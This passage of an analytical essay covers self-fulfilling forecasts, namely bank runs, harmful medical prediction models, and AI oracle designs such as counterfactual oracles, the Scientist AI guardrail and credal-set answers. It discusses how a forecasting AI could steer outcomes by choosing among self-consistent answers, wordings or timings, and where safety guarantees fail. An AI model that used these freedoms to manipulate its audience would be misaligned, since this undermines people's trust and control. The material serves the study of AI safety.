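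Small errors have this effect because they remove common knowledge. Everyone may know that the currency is sound without knowing that everyone else knows it, so each speculator has to guess what the others believe. Those guesses make behaviour depend on the state of the economy, so speculators can no longer all switch together from one self-fulfilling belief to another.

A sufficiently precise public signal brings the multiplicity back. Morris and Shin (2001), in *Rethinking Multiple Equilibria in Macroeconomic Modeling*, derive the condition for a bank. A depositor who stays receives a benefit of r minus the share of depositors who withdraw, where r measures the return on the bank's investments, and a depositor who withdraws receives zero. Public information says that r is normally distributed around a mean m with precision a (the inverse of the variance). Each depositor also has a private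 signal with precision b. In equilibrium, depositors withdraw if their combined estimate of r is below a threshold k, which solves

k = Φ(√γ (k − m)), where γ = a²(a + b)/(b(a + 2b)).

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and the right-hand side is the share of withdrawals that a depositor at the threshold expects. The solutions are the points where this curve meets the diagonal, as with a response function. Its steepest slope is √(γ/2π), so there is only one equilibrium if

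γ ≤ 2π.

For example, let m be 0.5, a be 100 and b be 1,000. Then γ is about 5.2, and the only threshold is 0.5. Doubling the precision of the public information raises γ to about 21.8 and gives three possible thresholds, near 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. Almost any estimate of r between 0 and 1 is then compatible with both staying and withdrawing. When private signals are much more precise than public ones, γ is close to a²/(2b), so private precision must quadruple each time public precision doubles for the threshold to stay unique.

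A published forecast is a public signal in this sense, because all depositors can read it and know that the others can too. A well-informed forecast of a run also reveals what the forecaster knows about the bank's investments, so publishing it raises a, and a better forecaster raises it more. A question with one equilibrium before the forecast may have several after it. In the model, though, the public signal comes from nature, not from someone with a preferred outcome. The result shows that a forecaster can gain a choice between equilibria, but not how much it could use that choice once depositors suspected its motives.

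*Speculative Attacks* (Heinemann and Illing, 2000) extends the uniqueness result to a broader class of probability distributions and shows that it holds even with "sunspots", public events that carry no information about the economy. So if private information is precise enough, a forecaster known to be guessing can't coordinate anyone, even by making the forecast public.

An informative signal can have a large effect even when the equilibrium is unique. With a = 100 and b = 1,000, lowering the public mean from 0.5 to 0.45 raises the withdrawal threshold from 0.5 to about 0.76, because depositors react both to the bad news and to knowing that others have seen it. Morris and Shin (1998) recommend prominent public announcements for calming markets because they restore common knowledge. In their model, this works if the announcement shows that the economy is in the range where no attack can be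 profitable, but if it shows that the economy is in the middle range, common knowledge restores both equilibria.

### Forecasters that predict each other

Several forecasters can end up at a fixed point even if each ignores its own influence. Rubi and Johannes imagine two companies whose systems both forecast semiconductor prices. Each system answers as if nobody will see its own forecast, but accounts for people seeing the other's. Each therefore predicts the world that results from the other's forecast, and the two forecasts are in equilibrium only at a fixed point.

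In the bank-run example, the first system reports p = f(q) and the second reports q = f(p), the same equations as in the two-bank example. Each system has exactly one answer given the other's, but the two equations together have three solutions. Neither system chooses among them, and if the systems revise in turn, the starting forecast determines which solution they reach, as it does in retraining. A third party who could set the starting forecast would therefore control the result. So would either system if it had a preference, since it could announce 0.9 and wait for the other to agree.

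### Would a myopic forecaster use these freedoms?

The best reply in defense of the uniqueness argument is that most of these freedoms are useful only to a forecaster that looks beyond the current question. A myopic forecaster has no reason to give up accuracy now to gain influence later. In the example with daily withdrawals, it would publish 0.59, because today's forecast can't affect today's event and an honest forecast earns the highest expected score. It would not decline a question to protect its record, or publish 0.9 for one bank to improve its score on another.

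Making the forecaster myopic is a strong reply to concerns about timing, memory and the choice of questions, but it fails for wording, which affects the event in the current question. Suppose a myopic forecaster maximises its score and can choose between two wordings, one with its only fixed point at 0.6 and the other with its only fixed point at 0.9. It will choose the second, because the event is more predictable there and an honest forecast scores higher. Preventing this requires a forecaster that ignores the consequences of its answer altogether, or someone else to write the words.

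Myopia also depends on what counts as one question. If the newspaper asks for a table of risks at both banks and scores the table as a whole, the pairs (0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.9) are two possible answers to one question. They get the same score, so the forecaster can choose between them on any slight preference. Asking for the forecasts separately prevents this only if the forecaster treats the other bank's figure as given. A forecaster that expects its copies to reason as it does may not treat it that way. Developers also still can't verify that a forecaster is myopic.

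When a forecaster is perfectly myopic, the people who run it still choose its questions. An editor can steer depositors by choosing which bank to ask about, on which day and in what words, even if the forecaster has no preferences.

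## When the only self-consistent forecast does harm

Suppose other people have chosen the question, its wording, its audience and the time of publication. The question has one fixed point, and the forecaster honestly reports it. The forecaster has nothing left to choose, so can't manipulate anyone. The last step of the uniqueness argument is to infer from this that the forecast is safe.

Take a bank that has a 0.1 probability of a run if the newspaper publishes nothing about it. If the newspaper publishes any forecast p, the probability becomes

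f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p.

Seeing the bank's name beside any risk figure makes depositors nervous, and a higher figure makes them more nervous. The slope is 0.5, so the only fixed point is 0.9. If the newspaper publishes that forecast for 100 such banks, about 90 suffer runs, compared with about 10 if it had published nothing. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because runs follow 90% of them.

The forecaster gained nothing from the harm, because under the quadratic rule an accurate forecast of 0.1 that nobody read would have earned the same average score.

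### The announcement and the number

Publishing the baseline figure of 0.1 would raise the probability of a run to 0.5, because any published figure alarms depositors. The forecast would then be false, and an honest forecaster would have to replace it with a higher one, which would alarm depositors further. The successive corrections (0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 0.85) approach 0.9. Half of the 0.8 increase in the probability of a run therefore comes from publishing a figure at all, and the other half comes from raising that figure from 0.1 to 0.9.

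For a straight-line response with slope s and a baseline b, the total effect of publishing the fixed point p* is

p* − b = (f(b) − b)/(1 − s).

The numerator is the effect of announcing the baseline figure, and dividing by 1 − s adds the effect of the corrections. In the example, this gives 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For the earlier bank, with a baseline of 0.05 and the response 0.72 + 0.2p, it gives 0.68/0.8 = 0.85. Most of that harm comes from mentioning the bank at all. If announcing the baseline figure had no effect, the baseline would be the fixed point, and publishing it would do no harm.

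An honest forecaster can't prevent either part of the harm. Announcing 0 would limit the risk to 0.45, the lowest possible with any announcement, but that forecast would be wrong by 45 percentage points. Only the person who decides whether to publish can keep the risk at 0.1, by withholding the forecast.

### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Hospitals face the same problem when they use predictions to decide whom to treat. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a medical centre that wants to reduce overtreatment of patients with end-stage cancer. It reserves radiotherapy for those likely to live longest, and builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model gives them low chances of survival and the centre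 stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre now withholds it from the patients who benefit and continues to treat those who don't.

Suppose the centre used to give radiotherapy to all its patients, 100 with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. Of those with slow-growing tumours, 60% survive six months with or without treatment. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive with it and 20% without it. The model, trained on the old records, predicts 60% survival for the first group and 40% for the second. The centre now treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, so the patients with fast-growing tumours go untreated and 20 more of them die within six months.

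The centre has made outcomes worse for patients with fast-growing tumours, who already had the poorer prognosis, and this improves the model's score on the usual measure of performance. Doctors often judge prediction models by discrimination, meaning how well the model separates patients who survive from patients who die. The standard measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen survivor had a higher predicted chance of survival than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. The AUC was 0.60 before the change. Afterwards, 60 of the 80 survivors have slow-growing tumours and 80 of the 120 patients who died had fast-growing ones, which gives an AUC of about 0.71.

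Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this happens generally in a simple setting. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, and a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now treats only patients whose predicted probability exceeds a threshold. They call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once the hospital uses it. If the model predicts survival and the treatment never reduces anyone's chance of surviving, the model is always self-fulfilling, whatever its AUC was before. It is also harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited from it.

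A higher AUC can also be a sign of benefit. Which it is depends on the old policy and on whom the hospital now treats, as van Amsterdam and colleagues set out:

| Whom the hospital treats now | Whom it treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
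| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

In their simulations, harmful models appeared even when treatment effects weren't extreme, and some raised the AUC by more than 0.1. Because the patients are invented, the results don't show how many hospitals have such a model.

Checking calibration would expose the cancer model at first, since it predicts that 40% of these patients will survive six months and only 20% now do. But if the centre retrains it on the new data, the model will predict 20%. Later checks will find no error because that forecast is correct, yet the centre will still withhold treatment, which halves the patients' chance of survival. The 20% forecast is also the only fixed point. Any forecast up to 50% leads to 20% survival, and any higher forecast leads to 40%, so no forecast that keeps these patients in treatment would be correct.

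Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both on the old records and in use, the hospital's change of policy made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital treats the same patients as before, or the treatment has no effect on the patients whose care changed. This result doesn't show that the bank forecast of 0.9 or the retrained cancer model is harmless, because each is calibrated only to the outcomes that occur once people act on it. Requiring calibration in both settings would protect against harm, but the hospital would then approve only models that don't change outcomes.

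*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) shows that decisions based on calibrated predictions do no harm on average, although they can still harm a subgroup. This guarantee does not extend to forecasts that create the risk they predict.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial as a better test. Some care teams, chosen at random, have access to the model and others don't, and the difference in patient outcomes between the two groups shows whether the model helps. Where a trial isn't possible, hospitals can monitor outcomes and changes in treatment, although other changes at the same time can distort a before-and-after comparison. For new models, the researchers suggest predicting each patient's outcome with and without treatment, instead of under the hospital's past treatment policy. They criticise US and European regulators' guidance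 for focusing mainly on predictive performance after a model comes into use.

### When nobody observes the baseline

This kind of harm can be hard to discover, for example in intensive care. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient doesn't get it and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts 0%.

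If better equipment later raised survival with ECMO to 30%, a forecast of 30% would also be self-consistent, because patients with that forecast would get ECMO. But retraining would keep the forecast at 0%, because the hospital would have no records of treated patients of this kind to learn from.

In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what such records leave out. They studied 1,431 patients at one centre who never regained consciousness after a cardiac arrest and whose prospects with full treatment were uncertain. Of these, 867 died after doctors withdrew life support because they expected a poor neurological outcome. The other 564 died of organ failure or another arrest, and doctors may have limited treatment for some of them. Groups of three or four experts then judged each patient's chance of waking and leaving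 hospital alive if treatment had continued.

In 913 cases (64%), at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more, and in 443 cases (31%), at least one put it at 5% or more. Every expert put it at 1% or more in only 227 cases (16%). The median estimate was below 1%, so the study doesn't suggest that most of these patients would have recovered. But it shows that experts disagree about the baseline, and no outcome can settle the disagreement. *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* makes this point with a comatose man whose doctors and family withdraw treatment after a poor prognosis, which means nobody can learn from the mistake if the prognosis was wrong.

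### Accuracy and welfare

When forecasts pass the accuracy tests that Perdomo uses, outcomes look as if they were drawn from the forecaster's own probabilities. An observer who sees only forecasts and outcomes could therefore believe that the forecaster had no influence. A hundred banks that each had a 90% chance of failing anyway produce the same record as a hundred fairly sound banks that the newspaper pushed to the same risk.

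Perdomo's warning that accurate forecasts can be undesirable concerns squared error rather than harm to people, as with the stable points of high statistical loss described earlier. In the bank example, the fixed point has an expected squared error of only 0.09, the same as an accurate forecast at the baseline. A forecaster trying to reduce this error further would announce 1, which lowers the error to 0.05 but raises the risk of a run to 0.95.

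Perdomo notes that developers can instead choose a loss that rewards a particular outcome. A loss that counted only bank runs would lead the forecaster to announce 0, and the risk of a run would be 0.45 instead of 0.9. Depositors would be better off than under the honest forecast, but the published figure would be false and the forecaster would be designed to steer the outcome.

### How bad a self-consistent forecast can be

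The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. In *Predicting perverse donors*, a donor has written a charity a cheque for £1,000,000 but first asks it to predict the donation. If the charity predicts £P, the donor tears up the cheque and writes one for £(P − 1). The only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor adds a pound instead, up to a maximum of £2,000,000, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000. The results are the same if the donor adds or subtracts a penny instead of a pound, whatever the amount of the original cheque.

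This argument holds even when only one prediction is accurate, as is the case for each donor. But it depends on the donation responding steeply to the prediction. Predicting the original £1,000,000 would cost the charity only £1. The loss grows to £1,000,000 because the donation follows the prediction pound for pound, so each correction makes another one necessary. If the donor instead moved 90% of the way from £1,000,000 to the predicted amount and then subtracted £1, the only accurate prediction would be £999,990. If the donor moved 99.9% of the way, it would be £999,000.

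A small disturbance can therefore do great damage only when the slope is close to 1. But even with a gentle slope, the damage can be great if the act of publishing a forecast has a large effect. If publishing a forecast caused a run with probability 0.9, whatever the figure, the slope would be zero and the only fixed point would be 0.9, however sound the bank was before.

Armstrong considers accepting predictions that are only approximately right, such as those within £1 of the donation. Every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 then qualifies, so the forecaster can choose among many predictions instead of being limited to one.

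Some of Armstrong's other examples depend more on having several fixed points. The owner of a company with $100,000 in yearly profit asks an AI system to predict next year's profit. If it predicts zero, the owner may give up and close the company. If it predicts $10 million, the owner may cancel everything except the one risky project that could earn that much, and the extra funding may make it succeed. In the most extreme version, the digits of the predicted profit spell out advice to build a superintelligent AI, which then produces exactly that profit. A system that could choose among these answers would have enormous influence, which it would lose if the question had only one fixed point and that point was ordinary. But if every ordinary forecast were slightly wrong once announced, an extraordinary one might be the only exact fixed point.

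### Harmless forecasts and helpful warnings

One reply is that most forecasts are harmless. Armstrong largely agrees, writing that donations don't normally depend much on predictions and that real self-fulfilling predictions tend to occur where events could easily have gone either way. Some medical evidence supports this. *Prognostic value of ‘late’ electroencephalography recordings in patients with cardiopulmonal resuscitation* describes patients whose doctors continued life support despite poor findings after a cardiac arrest, and reports no unexpected late recovery over long-term follow-up. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* calls a prophecy "operative" if it changes only how the predicted outcome comes about, and "transformative" if it changes the outcome itself. Withdrawing life support from a patient who would have died anyway is operative, so the baseline and the fixed point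 are the same in that case.

To rely on this reply for a particular question, a reader needs two facts. If L is the Lipschitz constant of f and is below 1, publishing the fixed point changes the probability by at most

|f(b) − b|/(1 − L).

If L is 0.5 and announcing the baseline figure moves the probability by at most 0.01, publishing the self-consistent forecast can add at most two percentage points to the risk. An L below 1 guarantees a unique fixed point but does not by itself limit the harm, because the baseline is not part of the response function. The electroencephalography study provides some evidence about the baseline, but only for patients whose doctors decided to continue treatment, and those patients may differ from the others.

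Another reply is that warnings often help by prompting people to prevent the predicted harm. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis within the next six hours. Doctors who see a high forecast give fluids and hydrocortisone, which may prevent the drop. Suppose the baseline risk is 0.6 and the doctors' response to a forecast p changes the risk to f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p. The only fixed point is 0.4, so the honest forecast lowers the risk by 20 percentage points.

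However, a negative slope is not enough to show that a warning helps. Suppose the risk is 0.5 with no forecast and 0.9 − 0.2p after a forecast of p is published. Higher forecasts lower the risk, but the fixed point is 0.75, so publishing it does harm by raising the risk from 0.5 to 0.75. The slope measures only how the risk changes from one published forecast to another, and judging whether a warning helps requires comparing the risk after publication with the risk when nothing is published.

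Helpful warnings are also hard to judge by their record. If a model trained on untreated patients keeps predicting a risk of 0.6 and doctors prevent half of those cases, the observed rate is 0.3 and the model appears to overestimate the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues warn that hospitals may then lose trust in a model because its warnings helped prevent cases.

### Deciding whether to publish

The strongest defence is that an honest forecaster doesn't force anyone to publish. An editor who knows that publication would raise the risk of a run from 0.1 to 0.9 can leave the forecast out of the newspaper. The forecast would then be one input to a decision, and whoever makes that decision would be responsible for the harm.

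But the editor can't decide whether to publish from the honest forecast alone. Suppose two banks both have the response 0.45 + 0.5p, whose unique fixed point is 0.9, so the forecaster reports 0.9 for each. The first has a baseline of 0.1, and publication will probably destroy the bank. The second has a baseline of 0.97, and publication slightly improves its chances, perhaps because the warning prompts a rescue. The right decision is different for each bank, so the editor also needs the baseline, and has to weigh the change in risk against whatever readers gain from the forecast.

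The editor could ask for a separate forecast of what will happen if nobody publishes anything, and some oracle designs replace the public forecast with such a forecast. Past cases can also help. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests distinguishing decisions that doctors made without an AI prediction, or cases where they continued treatment even though the AI predicted a poor outcome. Those patients may have been healthier or had more determined families, so their results can mislead.

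Choosing at random which forecasts to publish avoids that bias. A handful of cases would be enough to detect an effect as large as the one in the bank example, but detecting an increase from 0.10 to 0.12 would take nearly 4,000 banks in each group at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. The banks whose forecasts were published would also suffer any harm that publication causes.

The baseline can change once people know how the editor decides what to publish. Suppose the newspaper regularly publishes the risk for twenty banks and leaves out any bank that a forecast would endanger. Depositors who notice a missing name may take the omission as a warning and withdraw their money. The figure of 0.1 came from a time when nobody expected a forecast, so it may no longer hold when the newspaper withholds one. To decide well, the editor has to know how depositors react to omissions under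 the newspaper's policy.

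## Designs that fix the answer by a rule

In the uniqueness argument, the audience's response function f determines how many fixed points, and therefore how many possible answers, a question has. A designer can avoid this dependence by adopting a rule that gives exactly one answer for any f. Three designs do this, but each lacks something that a unique fixed point was supposed to provide.

### Forecasts for a world where nobody reads them

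Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a "counterfactual oracle", which forecasts what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. With a small probability, an automatic system hides the forecast from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the forecast. They call this an erasure. In all other cases people read the forecast, and the forecaster's reward is zero whatever happens. If b is the probability of the event after an erasure, the expected reward for a report p is

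(probability of erasure) × S(p, b).

Nobody reads an erased forecast, so b does not depend on p. Scoring-rule theory requires this independence, and with it restored, a strictly proper rule again makes b the only best report. The forecaster can still influence readers in the unscored cases but gains nothing by it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) notes that the system is unable to influence the world whenever it has an incentive to do so.

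In the scored cases the response function is constant at b, so b is its only fixed point. The design therefore guarantees a single answer for every audience, which is the second premise of the uniqueness argument. It does not guarantee the first premise, because b is usually not a fixed point of f, the response of people who read the forecast. For the bank with a baseline of 0.1 and the response f(p) = 0.45 + 0.5p, the counterfactual forecast is 0.1, and publishing it raises the risk to 0.5.

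Armstrong and O'Rourke showed this gap with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was erased, the company earned between 0 and 25. When a forecast was published, the company earned 70% of what it would have earned after an erasure, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 after an erasure therefore earned 7.8 if the network published a forecast of 6, and the only forecast that would have come true was 10.5. The network's error on erased forecasts fell to zero, but its error on published forecasts did not. Once the network has learned the profits that follow erasures, every company with a published forecast earns 30% more than predicted, which gives an average squared error of about 19.

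The forecaster learns only from erasures. If the newspaper hides 1% of its forecasts, it has to ask 100,000 questions to collect 1,000 scored outcomes. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, later showed that the method doesn't need a reward and also works for a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence. In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures happen only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning, so readers never lose an answer, but the forecast is only as accurate as that model.

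Heitzig objects that the answer assumes nobody reads the forecast, which is false once people have read it. A depositor who relies on the forecast of 0.1 underestimates the risk by 40 percentage points.

This objection is strong when people use the forecast to learn what will happen, but weak when they use it to decide what to do. A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient with sepsis is better served by the baseline risk of 0.6 than by the self-consistent forecast of 0.4, which already includes the effect of doctors' responses. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* makes a similar point about questions on future risks, where people want predictions that lead them to prevent the predicted outcome.

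For some questions, the answer is the same whether or not people read it. If someone asks which of the 26 companies will earn the most, the counterfactual answer is the company that would earn 25. Publishing that forecast raises its profit to 32.5, so it stays first. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such questions "top answer preserving". They recommend such questions for another of their designs, an oracle whose answers people always read but which can only choose from a short list.

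### What happens after an erasure

After an erasure the newspaper has no forecast, so it may be tempted to ask again. Suppose it asks identical systems, one after another, until a forecast gets through. The first system's erased forecast is then scored in a world where depositors read a later one. If all the systems reason alike, each has to report a number p with p = f(p), so the forecast for this bank is 0.9 again. If a bank has several fixed points, the problem of choosing between them also returns. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid asking again after an erasure.

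Other people's oracles can cause the same problem. If two newspapers erase their forecasts at different times, each system learns from cases where depositors could read the other's forecast. The newspapers could coordinate their erasures, or stop using such systems until the erased question has been settled. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) goes further and recommends asking for predictions about a world with no powerful AI systems. This would remove the influence of other forecasters, but the answer would describe a world even less like the reader's.

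Someone also has to define the baseline. If the newspaper prints a blank space in place of an erased forecast, b includes depositors' reaction to the blank. The newspaper could instead ask what would happen if nobody had ever requested a forecast, but it could never observe that outcome. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that if such an assumption contradicts the system's training data, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could look valid. It suggests having a second copy of the system judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm. Rubi and Johannes conclude in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that the counterfactuals developers know how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement.

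### Separating prediction from publication

The research organisation LawZero is building the Scientist AI, a design by Bengio and colleagues. It keeps the forecast's influence in the calculation but divides the work between two components. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, and code called the Scaffold decides what to publish.

The Predictor's training target is a Bayesian posterior, obtained by updating a prior over possible causal models of the world on a fixed dataset. The posterior treats a published forecast as an intervention, written do(·). If a well-informed forecaster announces a 0.9 risk of a bank run, the announcement is normally evidence that the bank is weak. Under an intervention, that evidence is excluded and only the announcement's effects count, as if someone other than the forecaster had set the number.

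The Predictor can therefore estimate what would follow each possible announcement. Each such question has one correct answer, even if f jumps or has several fixed points, because the data and the prior determine a unique posterior with no condition on how the audience reacts. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their formal language does not yet include do-questions, and they leave that extension to later work.

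These answers are harder to estimate than to define. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, propose training on questions about what would happen if the system gave various answers, but say that evaluating such questions accurately is an open problem. The newspaper publishes one figure per bank, so it never observes what other figures would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data.

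The fixed-point problem returns when the Scaffold has to publish one number. Bengio and colleagues require the published number q to satisfy a consistency constraint:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

Here y is the event, x is the context, Q is the Predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the published forecast. If the Predictor knows the response function f, the right-hand side is f(q), so the constraint is f(q) = q, which may have several solutions or none.

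Bengio and colleagues require every choice outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria. The Scaffold may, for example, compare candidates by how closely they satisfy the constraint, by calibration on the dataset, or by the predicted probability of a harmful event specified by the designers. If that event is a bank run and the Scaffold picks the candidate with the lowest probability, it would publish 0.1 for the bank with fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Fornasiere and colleagues mention another rule, choosing the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer closest to even odds, the Scaffold would publish 0.6. Both rules can be audited, but the chance of a run would be 10% under the first and 60% under the second.

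If no number satisfies the constraint, the Scaffold can publish one that comes close. In the example of the regulator who guarantees deposits once the published risk reaches 0.5, the bank's actual risk is 70% without the guarantee and 5% with it. A forecast just under 0.5 is therefore wrong by about 0.2, and a forecast of exactly 0.5 is wrong by 0.45. A Scaffold that minimises error publishes the lower figure, which leaves the bank without the guarantee, while one that minimises predicted harm publishes 0.5 or more, which triggers it.

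With this design, the third step of the uniqueness argument therefore holds for the Predictor, because it has no choice to make. The Scaffold still steers whenever it picks a fixed point because of that point's consequences, but people now write the reasons for the choice in advance and can inspect them.

### The guardrail and the safety theorem

Bengio and colleagues also address the last step of the uniqueness argument, which infers that an honest forecast is a safe one. Before the Scaffold publishes a forecast, the Predictor estimates the probability of the harmful event with and without publication. If publication raises the event's log-odds by at least a chosen threshold, the Scaffold withholds the forecast.

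For the bank with baseline 0.1, publishing the fixed point of 0.9 raises the odds of a run from 1:9 to 9:1. This increases the log-odds by about 4.4, so a threshold of 1 would keep the forecast out of the newspaper. For a bank with the same response but a baseline of 0.97, publication lowers the log-odds, so the Scaffold releases the forecast. The two banks have the same unique fixed point, but the guardrail gives different results because it takes the baseline into account. However, it relies on withholding being the cautious option, which may be false if depositors treat silence as a warning.

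The paper calculates the harm for a number that at least approximately satisfies the consistency constraint, but the guarded system in its main theorem publishes the Predictor's plain estimate Q(y | x), which need not satisfy the constraint.

The theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one whose guarded forecasts, taken together, raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set limit. It states that

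probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group of randomly initialised Predictors with similar training loss. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1 and gives no protection.

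The proof is a few lines of algebra, so the result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice. They argue that C is small because training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its forecasts, a property they call consequence-invariance. They argue that R is small because serious harm usually requires many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot harms 100 users only if the Predictor wrongly approves 100 replies to each of them. The theorem does not assume that errors are independent, but if they were, and 1% of Predictors made each one, the share making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000.

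A single forecast may be enough to cause a bank run. If 1% of the Predictors at some level of loss fail to notice that publishing the forecast would endanger the bank, R is at least 0.01. Bengio and colleagues say their argument is meant for harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause, so it gives little reason to think the simplest performative forecasts are safe.

The theorem leaves out several other sources of harm:

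- honest mistakes due to too little data or computation
- deliberate misuse
- a prior or dataset that someone has designed to steer the posterior
- agents built on top of the Predictor
- interactions between several Predictors.

It also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so a hazard that the data don't reveal doesn't count.

Even if the Predictor is perfectly honest, we must also assume that its guarded forecasts are safe together, because the guardrail checks them one at a time. Twenty forecasts that each raise the log-odds of a banking crisis by 0.2 are each far below a threshold of 1, but if their effects add up, together they multiply the odds by about 55.

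### Answering with a set

Heitzig's paper responds to this design with a rule for choosing what to publish that doesn't depend on a definition of harm. The oracle announces a credal set C, which may contain many probabilities. The probability of the event after this announcement is f(C). Announcing the empty set ∅ means declining to answer, so f(∅) is the baseline.

Requiring only that the resulting probability f(C) lie in C still leaves the oracle a choice. In the startup founder example, {0.1} and {0.9} both meet this condition, and neither contains a smaller set that does. The whole range from 0 to 1 always meets it too, but gives the founder no information.

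Heitzig therefore imposes a stricter condition, called strong self-consistency:

C = {f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C}.

A reader who receives C may narrow it to any smaller set C′ and act as if the oracle had announced C′. The condition requires that the resulting probability always be in C, and that every probability in C result from at least one such reading. Declining to answer counts as one of the readings, so the baseline is always in C.

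The right-hand side defines an operator F that maps a set C to the set of all probabilities that subsets of C can bring about. C is strongly self-consistent if F(C) = C, which makes it a fixed point of F rather than of the original response to single numbers.

Enlarging C never removes anything from F(C), because a larger set contains every subset of the smaller one. The Knaster–Tarski theorem guarantees that such a map has a smallest fixed point. To prove this, consider every set C for which F(C) lies inside C. The full range from 0 to 1 is one such set. Let M be the intersection of all of them. M lies inside each C, so F(M) lies inside F(C) and therefore inside C. Since this holds for every C, F(M) lies inside M. Applying F again shows that F(F(M)) lies inside F(M), so F(M) is also one of these sets and must contain M. Hence F(M) = M. Every other fixed point is also one of these sets, so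 it contains M, which makes M the smallest.

Unlike Brouwer's theorem, this argument doesn't require a continuous response, and it picks out one particular solution. In the example of the regulator's guarantee, suppose the risk of a run is 0.7 without a forecast and the regulator reacts to the highest figure in the announced set. If the oracle starts from this baseline, announcing {0.7} lowers the risk to 0.05, and announcing {0.05} raises it back to 0.7. The smallest strongly self-consistent set is {0.05, 0.7}. No single number would be correct, but the oracle can announce this pair, and the risk is then 0.05.

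The design guarantees the third step of the uniqueness argument for any audience, because the rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose. It does this by allowing the answer to be more than one number. A single number p is strongly self-consistent only if the baseline and the response to p both equal p. Whenever publishing a fixed point would change the probability of the event, the oracle has to announce more than one value.

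### The startup founder's answer

For the startup, Heitzig assumes that announcing a single number p leads to a probability of success of

g(p) = p − (25/36)(3p + 1)(p − 0.1)(p − 0.8)(p − 0.9).

The fixed points are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and the baseline is 0.4. If the oracle announces a set whose midpoint is m and whose width is w, the probability becomes

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w) g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

So the founder and investors react to the middle of the range, but a wide range also pulls the outcome back towards the baseline.

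The oracle can build its answer in steps, starting from the empty set. Each new set contains the outcomes that would follow from announcing each subset of the previous one. Announcing the empty set leads to 0.4, so the first new set is {0.4}. Announcing 0.4 leads to 0.31, so the next set is {0.31, 0.4}. Announcing 0.31 alone leads to 0.23, and announcing both values leads to 0.27, so the set grows to {0.23, 0.27, 0.31, 0.4}. Heitzig repeated this on a grid and arrived at all values from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.4.

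The answer contains the pessimistic fixed point, 0.1, but not 0.8 or 0.9. The process starts from a baseline below 0.8, the unstable fixed point that separates pessimistic outcomes from optimistic ones, so it never reaches the optimistic ones. Heitzig offers an "even-handed" variant that starts from the baseline and all the single-number fixed points together and gives the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9. If the oracle announces that interval, the startup succeeds with probability 0.41.

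An investor would probably treat "at most 0.4" very differently from "between 0.1 and 0.9". Heitzig calls the choice between the two versions "a real modelling decision", and the designer has to make it before the founder asks.

### Intervals and the bank with one fixed point

Sets with gaps are awkward to report, and computing them exactly can require a huge number of predictions. The sets in Heitzig's procedure can grow from 1 member to 2, 4, 16 and then 65,536. Allowing only intervals makes the problem much simpler. Heitzig proves that the smallest self-consistent interval then runs from the baseline to the fixed point that repeated correction reaches from there. This holds if the response to single numbers is continuous and never falls as the forecast rises, and if announcing an interval never leads to a probability outside the range of probabilities that announcing its members individually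 would cause.

For the bank with baseline 0.1, the corrections run from 0.1 through 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8 towards 0.9. The oracle announces the interval from 0.1 to 0.9, although the question has only one fixed point. The interval's width, 0.8, equals the increase in risk from publishing that fixed point. An editor who saw the interval would know that publication could change the risk a great deal.

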